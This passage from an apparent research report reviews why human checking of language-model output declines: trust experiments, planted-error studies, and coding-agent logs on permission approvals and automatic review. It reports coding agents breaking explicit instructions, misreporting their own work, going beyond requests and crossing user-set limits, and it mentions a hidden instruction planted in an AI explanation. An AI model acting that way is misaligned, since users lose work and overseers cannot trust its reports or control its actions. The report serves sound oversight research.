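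Suppose the firm's employees caught 27% of bad failures instead of 80%. At one failure in 10,000 uses, a $1 check would then save $1.35 on average instead of $4, so it would be only just worth making. Checking would stop paying for itself at failure rates below one in 13,500, instead of one in 40,000. A clean record would also be weaker evidence of a low failure rate, since each checked use would count as about a quarter of a trial. The 27% comes from people playing a game, and the figure for invoices is probably different. But an employee who has checked thousands of correct entries is in much the same position as the players, so her d has probably fallen since the first week.

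Researchers have tried many remedies, and most failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including showing searchers which parts of the image they haven't looked at, recording them on video, and making them wait before they answer. Planting known targets worked better. The study's 102 participants looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the images. They found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, and false alarms stayed rare. Airports in many countries already do something similar, projecting fake weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags, mainly to train and monitor staff.

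The benefit was narrow, however. When people looked for both Ts and Os, it depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind as the real one. It also seemed to come more from people's sense that targets were common than from the feedback. A firm can plant only the kinds of failure it has already thought of. By the same logic, if it planted wrong totals among its invoices, its employees would probably get better at spotting them but not much better at spotting a payment to the wrong supplier.

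Planting targets may not work better than simpler arrangements. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, detection was no better with planted targets than with two people screening each case. Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses mainly to drifting attention, whereas Becker and colleagues found that planted targets changed what searchers looked for. Both could apply to someone checking hundreds of invoices in a day.

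### After people see a machine fail

A well-known series of experiments found people too unforgiving of machines, although so far in this report they have seemed too forgiving. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast either how well business students had done, based on their application files, or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants then had to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Before betting, some watched the model make 10 or 15 forecasts and saw the correct answer each time.

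The model forecast more accurately than people in all five studies. People's average error was 15% to 29% greater than the model's for the students and nearly twice as great for the states. But in all four studies that compared people who had watched the model forecast with people who hadn't, those who had watched it were less likely to bet on it. Most of those who watched both the model and a person forecast had seen the model do better. In three of the four studies, even those who had seen it do better bet on it significantly less often than people who had never seen it forecast.

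Whether trust in a machine has fallen too far depends on what people would use in its place. In the first study, watching the model made people's expectations of it more realistic, though still too optimistic. People who hadn't seen any forecasts expected the model to come within five percentile points of the truth 47% of the time, while those who had watched it expected 28%. The bonuses that the model would have earned imply that the true figure was about 18%. But those who had watched it also expected their own forecasts to come that close 33% of the time, when the true figure was about 14%. Because they had lowered their opinion of the model but not of themselves, they preferred their own forecasts, which were less accurate.

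People don't avoid algorithms in general. Logg and co-authors found that people preferred advice from algorithms to advice from other people in a variety of estimation and forecasting tasks. They point out that the 2015 paper is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, although others have cited it as evidence of how often people use algorithms at all. In *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, participants' aversion disappeared as the AI error they learned about got smaller.

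People also react to how obvious a mistake is. Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, define a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. Blatant mistakes put participants off more than equally wrong mistakes that were harder to spot, both with a predictive model and, in one experiment, with a language model. Dreyfuss and Raux found something similar for failures on easy problems, but the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues did not find this effect.

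Participants avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that had. This result casts some doubt on Dietvorst and colleagues' view that people are especially intolerant of errors by machines. In most of their studies, participants chose between the algorithm's forecasts and their own, and people may be lenient with themselves. In the one study where the alternative was somebody else, watching that person forecast lowered participants' confidence in them.

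These findings are compatible with the gambling experiments because the participants had seen different things. Most of Hertwig's samplers saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would predict, or not at all. Dietvorst's participants saw a model err almost every time, since its predictions about students were off by an average of 23 percentile points. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use an algorithm if its errors were unseen or its predictions were nearly perfect. A language model that is right in 99% of uses and fails silently in some of the rest meets both conditions fairly well.

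It's less clear how long the aversion lasts. Dietvorst's participants made one decision soon after watching the model and had to keep to it for the rest of the task. In the repeated gambles, people reacted only mildly to the latest result and kept taking the risk. A user who stops using a model after a bad answer may well return to it within days, particularly if it saves her time, but none of these experiments followed people for that long.

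The same person can make both mistakes. Suppose the model often writes dates in the wrong format. The office manager notices immediately and, irritated, starts entering the dates herself, although she mistypes them more often than the model gets them wrong. Meanwhile, she stops checking the account numbers because she has never seen a wrong one. If the developer then fixes the date format, she will trust the model more, even though its account numbers are no more reliable than before.

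## Experiments with people who take advice from language models

The office manager noticed the wrong dates because she knew what the right ones looked like. But people often ask a language model about things they don't know, so they can't tell from the answer whether it is right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can still learn, by using a model, how much to trust it.

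Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was usually a language model (GPT-4.5 or GPT-5). The researchers told it to argue as persuasively as it could for an answer they had chosen. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

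| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback after each conversation | Switched, if adviser had been right 4 times of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | model | yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | model | no | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | model | yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | model | no | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | model | yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | person | yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Experiments 1 and 2 ended with a question the participant was unsure about. In Experiment 3, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to a final question that participants had answered correctly and felt 95% sure of on average. The experiment also randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. With feedback, 67% followed the adviser that had been right four times and 21% followed the one that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

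So everyone in the 67% gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Only 38% did so among people who had the same good adviser but never learned that it had been right. Feedback made people safer with a bad adviser but more likely to follow a good one's first mistake. A model that fails once in 1,000 uses has a 99.6% chance of getting four in a row right, so nearly all of its users would be in the same position as the group in which 67% switched to the wrong answer.

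People relied heavily on the adviser from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to start out wary and trust it more as it proved itself. In Experiment 2, where people got no feedback, their reliance didn't change from one conversation to the next. In Experiment 1, they did get feedback, and the share who gave in when an adviser that was right half the time disagreed with them fell from 77% in the first conversation to 54% in the fourth. It is less clear whether success raises reliance further. In Experiment 4, one comparison showed a rise from 74% to 90% after the model gave four right answers, but using a different baseline left the rise in doubt.

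This undercuts the idea that people will learn when to trust a model simply by using it. Using a model lowers their reliance on it only when they discover its errors, and they don't discover silent failures. Participants could partly tell true answers from false ones. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, those without feedback accepted 81% of the true answers that contradicted their own, but only 48% of the false ones. Yet after rejecting false answers they relied on the adviser as much as before, perhaps because nobody had confirmed that they were right to reject them.

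Even with feedback, people mostly learned how much to follow the adviser rather than which of its answers to follow. At the end of Experiment 1, when they were unsure of their own answer, they accepted false answers 82% of the time and true ones 76%. Knowing the subject helped more than feedback did. From all four experiments, the researchers estimated that a model arguing for a false answer would persuade 82% of people who were 50% sure of the right one, and 60% of those who were 90% sure.

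In Experiment 4, some people received advice from another participant instead of the model. A perfect record strongly affected how many people followed the model but hardly affected how many followed a person. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may see a model as more deterministic than a human, so its past performance seems a better guide to its future performance. If so, people are relying on the model to behave consistently, although language models are less consistent than ordinary software.

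None of these advisers resembles a model that fails once in a thousand uses. People whose adviser is wrong half the time have two errors to learn from in four conversations. Someone using the rarely failing model would wait 1,000 uses on average for the first error, even with perfect feedback, and would nearly always be right to follow its advice. The models in the experiments were also trying to persuade people, which an office assistant normally doesn't do. In Experiment 3, a conversation persuaded 42% of people, while a one-line hint with the same wrong answer persuaded 17%.

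### Planted errors among good answers

Other researchers have hidden errors in work that was otherwise sound. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

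Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no difference, which again suggests that using them doesn't by itself teach people when to check their output.

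Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one (40% against 39%). They fixed half of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure (12 of 24), but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. People may go by the latest result, being careful for a use or two after a failure and then relaxing, but those 11 tasks came from only six people. Participants improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had really done. Either this feedback or practice may explain the improvement.

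An experiment with radiologists comes closer to the situation where trust forms before the failure, although the advice came from a simulated image-reading system, not a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Since everyone saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much they contributed to the drop.

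Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The score is an average over all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

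Between about a quarter and two thirds of the work in these trials was flawed, far more than a user of a current model would encounter. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used the model's own mistakes instead of planting errors. Forty-six physicians answered questions about skin diseases, saw a model's answer with its sources, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

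The counts in the study imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians would therefore have scored higher by always accepting its advice. But they would then have been wrong in 48 decisions where their first answer was right, including 31 where they kept that answer. Accuracy treats a missed melanoma and a misnamed rash as equal errors, so it can't show whether keeping those 31 correct answers outweighed rejecting good advice elsewhere.

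People don't always rely too much on AI. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that quiz teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from right advice, while wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. AI advice changed few of their judgments, but more often for the worse: in 560 assessments with advice, they switched 38 right judgments to wrong and 29 wrong ones to right. Time pressure didn't make switches from right to wrong more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

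### What advice does to doubt

People who know they don't know something may look it up or ask a colleague. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test how an AI's answer affects that doubt. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their model almost always got wrong, so that following it would not be a sensible way to save effort.

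In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without the AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% while average confidence rose from 30 to 76.

Financial incentives helped a little. When people with the AI gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one, with a reminder before every question, they declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. They also asked for advice less often and got more answers right. But people without the AI declined 41% of the time under the same incentives. The effect persisted when the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search engines.

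When a model is usually right, answering more questions is mostly an improvement, so these figures are weak evidence about the total harm. They matter for rare failures because a feeling of not knowing is one of the few things that could prompt someone to check the one bad answer, and a fluent answer seems to remove that feeling.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment on how far advice moves people who already have a view. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information a person receives.) The 377 American participants each judged 160 photographs of faces. For each photograph, they estimated the chance that the person was over 21, read an AI's verdict that the person was "more likely" over or under 21, and could then revise their estimate.

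People who were confident in an estimate barely changed it when the AI agreed, but when the AI contradicted them, they changed it more than people who had been unsure. This happened even in the group that the researchers had told about the AI's accuracy. Under probability theory, when an adviser's accuracy is known, a contradiction should change a confident person's estimate less than an unsure person's. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and says "under 21". Someone who thought the chance of "over 21" was 50% should drop to 20%, while someone who thought it was 95% should drop only to about 83%.

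This can be consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that confident people were harder to persuade. Someone who starts at 95% can move a long way and still be above 50%, so she keeps her answer but loses much of her confidence in it. If she is right and the model is wrong, that loss could matter at the next step, for instance if a colleague also sides with the model.

### Remedies and what they cost

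Attempts to improve reliance have had mixed results. Among the 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, the intervention helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so the results may not hold for doctors or accountants.

People can commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which this made people less likely to agree with the AI, or reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Users liked it less, and it takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save. Answering first also isn't enough to prevent overreliance, since everyone in the experiments by Jones and colleagues and by Chanda and colleagues had done so. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises,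 found that physicians made better diagnoses with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

Deciding before seeing an AI's advice may even give people a reason to stop reading it. Spillner and colleagues had participants predict which students would drop out of university, then showed them an AI's prediction and, in most versions of the experiment, an explanation. In one easy case, where the AI agreed with what participants had already chosen, the explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong option. Of the people who saw that explanation, 87% missed the instruction.

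A general warning that an AI may be wrong is easy to add but achieves very little. In their review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they covered. In one experiment, medical students who read that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" took its advice no differently from students who had read no warning. Jones and colleagues had also told their participants that the adviser might be wrong. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail worked better, helping people catch errors in three kinds of task. But writing such a description requires knowing where the AI fails, and nobody may know that yet when failures are rare.

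The best evidence on displaying a model's uncertainty comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a trial with 72 physicians. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three cases contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, yellow or green light, which the researchers derived from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covered sound and flawed advice together, so it already includes any loss from physicians rejecting good recommendations. The method requires running three more models on every case, and the light would miss any mistake that all of the models share.

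Signs of reliability can also mislead people. When physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer in 77% of cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 34% if they saw no support. But when the physicians were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in only 35% of cases if a source seemed to support the model, compared with 92% if none did. Hiding the sources would therefore have protected some right answers but prevented many corrections.

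In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer and adding a disclaimer each made people less likely to adopt a model's numerical estimate outright. According to the paper, results from one task may not carry over to another.

An AI can give the arguments for and against several options and let the user choose. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested this with people who had to identify the legal provision that a piece of online content broke. When the AI was wrong by a narrow margin, people who saw the arguments chose the right provision 28 percentage points more often than people who got a recommendation with an ordinary explanation. This gain applies only to cases where the AI was wrong, and reading several arguments presumably takes longer than reading one answer.

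*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. With this screen, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

**Sending people only the doubtful cases.** A firm might have its employees review only the answers the model is unsure about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* examined 122 such questions, and the model was wrong on 76 of them. Seeing the model's two most likely answers helped people when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. Reviewers might do better if they saw the question without the model's answer, though they would then lose its help on the 46 questions it got right. Either way, they would never see failures in which the model was fully confident.

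Planting known errors among real work might keep reviewers alert, as it did for people searching images for letters. The nearest evidence for language models is the programming experiment, where people caught half of the silent defects immediately after a visible failure. If that alertness lasts for only one task, a firm would have to plant errors very often and make sure that none reached a customer.

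Planted errors could also make people reject good work. In Experiment 4 by Jones and colleagues, 90% of people followed a model with a perfect record and 55% followed one that had been wrong twice in four conversations, although the final advice was about as likely to be right as wrong. Whether planted errors are worth using depends on how much each rejection costs. Suppose they help the firm with 200 employees catch ten more of its 100 bad failures a year, which saves $500,000. If they also lead employees to throw out 3% of the model's good outputs and redo the work at $20 each, that costs the firm $600,000. If employees instead check those outputs at $1 each and keep them, it costs only $30,000.

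## How checking declines in everyday use

The office manager cut back her checks over a month. Researchers can't observe such a decline in an experiment that lasts an hour or two, so they need records of how people use a model week after week. The best published records come from coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, because these programs log each time a user approves, refuses or interrupts an action.

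### Approving more and interrupting more

Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asked for the user's approval before running commands or changing files. Users could also switch on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

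The rise in automatic approval could mean that users are growing careless. Anthropic thinks they are instead moving from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this reading less than it seems to. A user who approves every step can refuse a bad one at the prompt, so she rarely has to interrupt. Once she turns the prompts off, she can only stop the agent by interrupting, so she might interrupt more often even while paying less attention.

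This probably doesn't explain the whole rise. If it did, and if both kinds of session had the same number of turns, users would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in sessions with automatic approval and only 1% in sessions without it. That gap seems too large. Anthropic points out that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Some of the change may reflect differences between users rather than changes in their behavior. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use a coding agent that much may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

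In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users gave the agent missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and stepped in because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. This suggests they were watching at least some of the time, but these problems are visible on the screen, and the figures leave out harmful actions that nobody stopped.

People were also less involved in harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a human had some part in 87% of agent actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these estimates and sometimes counted human involvement where there was none. One likely reason for the drop is that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

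### What people do with a dangerous command

By August 2026, users of Claude Code were approving 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported a rate of 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A high approval rate doesn't show this by itself, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9% of them.

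To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. If employees at the firm with 200 people caught bad failures as rarely as these testers did, a check would save 68 cents on average and would no longer be worth its $1 cost.

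The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose, and people probably take more care with their own projects. But the stakes were as low at the start of a session as at the end, so they don't easily explain the decline. The testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic was also making the case for a product that replaces human approval.

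The same users are much more likely to say no when Claude Code presents a plan for approval, rejecting 39% of plans. A user may reject a plan simply because she prefers another approach, so this rate doesn't measure vigilance about danger, but it does suggest that people still read requests that seem worth reading. In this respect, Anthropic's account of a change in method seems right. However, an agent can use a dangerous command to carry out a sensible plan. A user who approves a plan to clean up old branches (parallel copies of a project) may not expect the agent to delete the ones her colleagues share.

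So the two readings may describe different failures. Users seem to watch for visible problems, such as an agent going in the wrong direction. They are much less likely to catch one bad command in a long run of harmless ones, like a rare weapon among thousands of X-rayed bags.

By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a permission prompt, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off entirely.

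Anthropic has since changed the default. According to its *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions start in a mode where a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. In the test with paid testers, this reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. For clearly dangerous commands, the switch looks like an improvement on what people were doing. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but new users now start without having formed the habit of reviewing actions.

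Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose between the two modes, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

### What developers noticed in 20,574 sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations between developers and several coding agents from September 2024 to April 2026. The researchers used a language model to look for every episode in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or intended, and the developer objected. It found 16,118 episodes, about eight for every ten sessions. Two human experts reviewed 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

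| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38% | expanded a small database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 23% | reported a successful upload that had failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% | caused a program to crash |
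| Misdiagnosed the project | 12% | treated an error in one file as a problem with stored data |
| Went beyond the request | 10% | changed code in response to a question |
| Ran a malformed command | 3% | used a wrong file path |

In 90.5% of the episodes, the agent only wasted the developer's effort and reduced their trust. In another 8.4%, it did damage that was easy to reverse. In the other eleven episodes, it did damage that was hard to reverse, such as rewriting a project's history or deleting unsaved work, and in most of these the agent crossed a limit the developer had explicitly set.

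Eleven failures in 20,574 sessions is about one in 1,900. At that rate, a developer would have a 59% chance of seeing no such failure in 1,000 sessions, so most developers would see none in months of daily use. The count is rough because the model that graded severity matched the human experts in only 64% of cases.

The study counted a problem only when a developer objected to it in the conversation, so developers noticed all 16,118 episodes. The conversations show how the problem ended in only 1,504 of them. In those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected 91% of the time and corrected itself without prompting 3% of the time. In the rest, the developer took over. Tang and colleagues conclude that the low level of damage depends on developers' constant review and may not last as people give agents longer tasks.

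Their comparison of two ways of working gives some support to this worry. Developers who use an agent inside a code editor tend to work closely with it, while those who use one from the command line tend to hand over larger tasks. Editor users objected to something about 13 times per 100 turns, compared with five for command-line users. But when command-line agents did damage, it more often affected the wider project (31% of cases, against 13% in the editor) or systems outside it (8% against 2%). Command-line users may have objected less because their agents made fewer mistakes per turn, or because they saw fewer of the mistakes. The logs don't show which, and the two groups also used different agents for different tasks.

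Users objected less often over the period, which could reflect better agents or less attention. The share of episodes in which an agent broke an explicit instruction rose in both settings. Misreporting also grew as a share of the total, but not significantly within either setting, so part of the increase may come from growing use of the command line. Misreports matter a great deal to users who have cut back on checking, because they may read only the agent's summary.

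Developers still do some reviewing. Baumann and colleagues, cited by Tang and colleagues, found that only 44% of the code written by command-line agents remained in the final version.

Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 public reports of coding agents that crossed a limit their user was relying on. No report described the user noticing a problem before the action began, and in 16 the user noticed only after damage had occurred. A person who stops an agent in time has less reason to file a report, so these numbers don't measure how often people fail to notice. In 17 cases, the user was relying on a safeguard but couldn't see what it covered. For example, one person's safety rules loaded only when the agent opened files in a particular way. Users like these may have stopped checking partly because they thought software was doing it for them.

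### What people say about their own checking

Logs of coding sessions don't cover most office work, where nobody records whether a person read a document before sending it, so researchers have to ask people. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own staff and interviewed 53 in 2025, and some worried that they were losing the skills to write and criticise code. One said that when producing output is so easy, it becomes harder to take the time to learn something. These worries come from people at a company that makes the model, and they don't measure whether anyone's skills declined.

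Self-reports may also miss an AI's influence, and better questions might not solve this. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Afterwards, they could mostly report their decisions correctly, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When justifying their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers, although 77% repeated its arguments.

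A survey of people who make decisions with an agent's help could establish fairly well what they decided, but it would underestimate how much of the decision came from the agent. Surveys also can't count missed errors, because an employee who has overlooked three silent failures will sincerely report that her checks are sufficient.

Reviewers' behavior is a better guide to whether checking has declined than their opinions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest tracking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, or spend no longer on complicated work than on simple work. They acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that employees might learn to satisfy the measure without reading any more carefully.

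### How a firm comes to depend on a model

A person who has stopped checking a language model's output can start again the next day, but a firm may find this much harder because it has since rearranged its work.

The best-documented pressure on checking is the amount of output. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026, agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many now build tools to monitor the agents instead. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, observes that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working, and that the first study doesn't discuss whether keeping them busy matters to the business. If managers treat a waiting agent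 as waste, they will see every careful check as a delay. Anthropic uses agents far more than most firms do, so its figures are probably at the upper extreme.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way developers build agents makes good oversight less likely. The user has to do her own job, approve the agent's actions, judge their safety and keep its plan in mind, while the information she needs goes by faster than she can read it, so she relies on rules of thumb. They cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They took no measurements themselves, but in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew, which supports the part of their argument about fatigue.

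Checking may also decline through a feedback loop. Developers often train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim. Training could then favour confident summaries that encourage them to look even less closely. This argument is plausible but untested. A test would have to show that approvals from tired users changed how a model writes.

Checking can decline when the workload grows but the number of reviewers does not. Suppose the office manager's firm receives 400 invoices a day. Entering one by hand takes three minutes, so the work takes three clerks. With the model, a clerk only has to check each entry, which takes one minute, so one clerk can check all 400 in under seven hours. The firm moves the other two to different jobs. This is sensible, and every entry still gets checked. Then business grows to 800 invoices a day. Checking them all would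 take more than 13 hours, so in an eight-hour day the clerk can check at most 60% of them, although nobody decided to leave the rest unchecked.

This example is invented, and the evidence for the step is indirect. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, describes few layoffs but reduced hiring and jobs reorganised around AI. That is consistent with firms growing without adding reviewers. But reduced hiring could affect any kind of job, so it doesn't establish that companies are cutting back on review.

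**Deadlines.** Once the model has made the firm faster, customers and managers plan around the new speed, and deadlines may tighten until they leave no time for checking. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees at Anthropic produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they adopted AI tools. The effect on deadlines is an inference.

If it does happen, a check can cost the firm more than it saves. In the earlier example, a check cost the firm $1 and saved it $4 on average. Suppose that each extra check now makes a payment late and costs $5 instead. The clerk should then skip the check, even though the model is no more reliable than before, because the firm has made checking too expensive.

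**Skills.** In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that operators who leave routine work to a machine lose the practice they need to take over when it fails, which she called an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues cite several studies that associate long use of AI with weaker skills, less vigilance or less critical thinking, so this step has been measured more than the others. But some of that evidence is only loosely related to checking. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which doesn't show whether they would miss a wrong account number.

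In the experiment with planted defects, the gap between advanced programmers and beginners showed that skill matters for catching silent failures. But the experiment compared different people, so it doesn't show that using an agent makes an advanced programmer less skilled. The greater risk may be that some people never learn the work. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic now hires a smaller share of junior technical staff. If other firms do the same, fewer people will have entered invoices or written code by hand long enough to know what a mistake looks like.

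Suppose a firm requires a clerk to compare every payment above $1,000 with the original invoice. On a busy Friday she skips a few comparisons, and nothing happens. If the language model fails badly in one of every 10,000 uses, she could skip 1,000 comparisons and still have a 90% chance that nothing would happen. Her colleagues see that she finishes earlier with no harm done, and they copy her. A new employee then learns the shorter version as the normal procedure. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had come to accept damaged seals because earlier flights had returned safely.

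For language models, this step rests mostly on analogy. The closest measurement is the steady growth in standing rules that let Claude Code run commands without a permission prompt. This growth shows a shortcut spreading among users, but many of them may have had good reasons to adopt it, and the figures don't show whether anyone copied a colleague.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the person has to authorise. The usage data suggest that people do adapt, by reading plans and interrupting the agent when they see a mistake. But they seem to adapt to the failures they meet, and most people haven't met the rare severe ones.

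When someone finally discovers a serious error, the firm may order its staff to go back to checking everything. But the clerk still has 800 invoices to process in eight hours, her two former colleagues have other jobs, and suppliers now expect same-day payment.

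## Cases in which the failure came after reliance had formed

The firm with 800 invoices a day is invented, but a few people have publicly described how they came to rely on a real model before it failed badly. Most of these accounts omit details such as how long the person had used the model or when they last checked its work. One of the most complete comes from Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, who works on getting models to do what people intend.

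### An agent that had only worked on a small inbox

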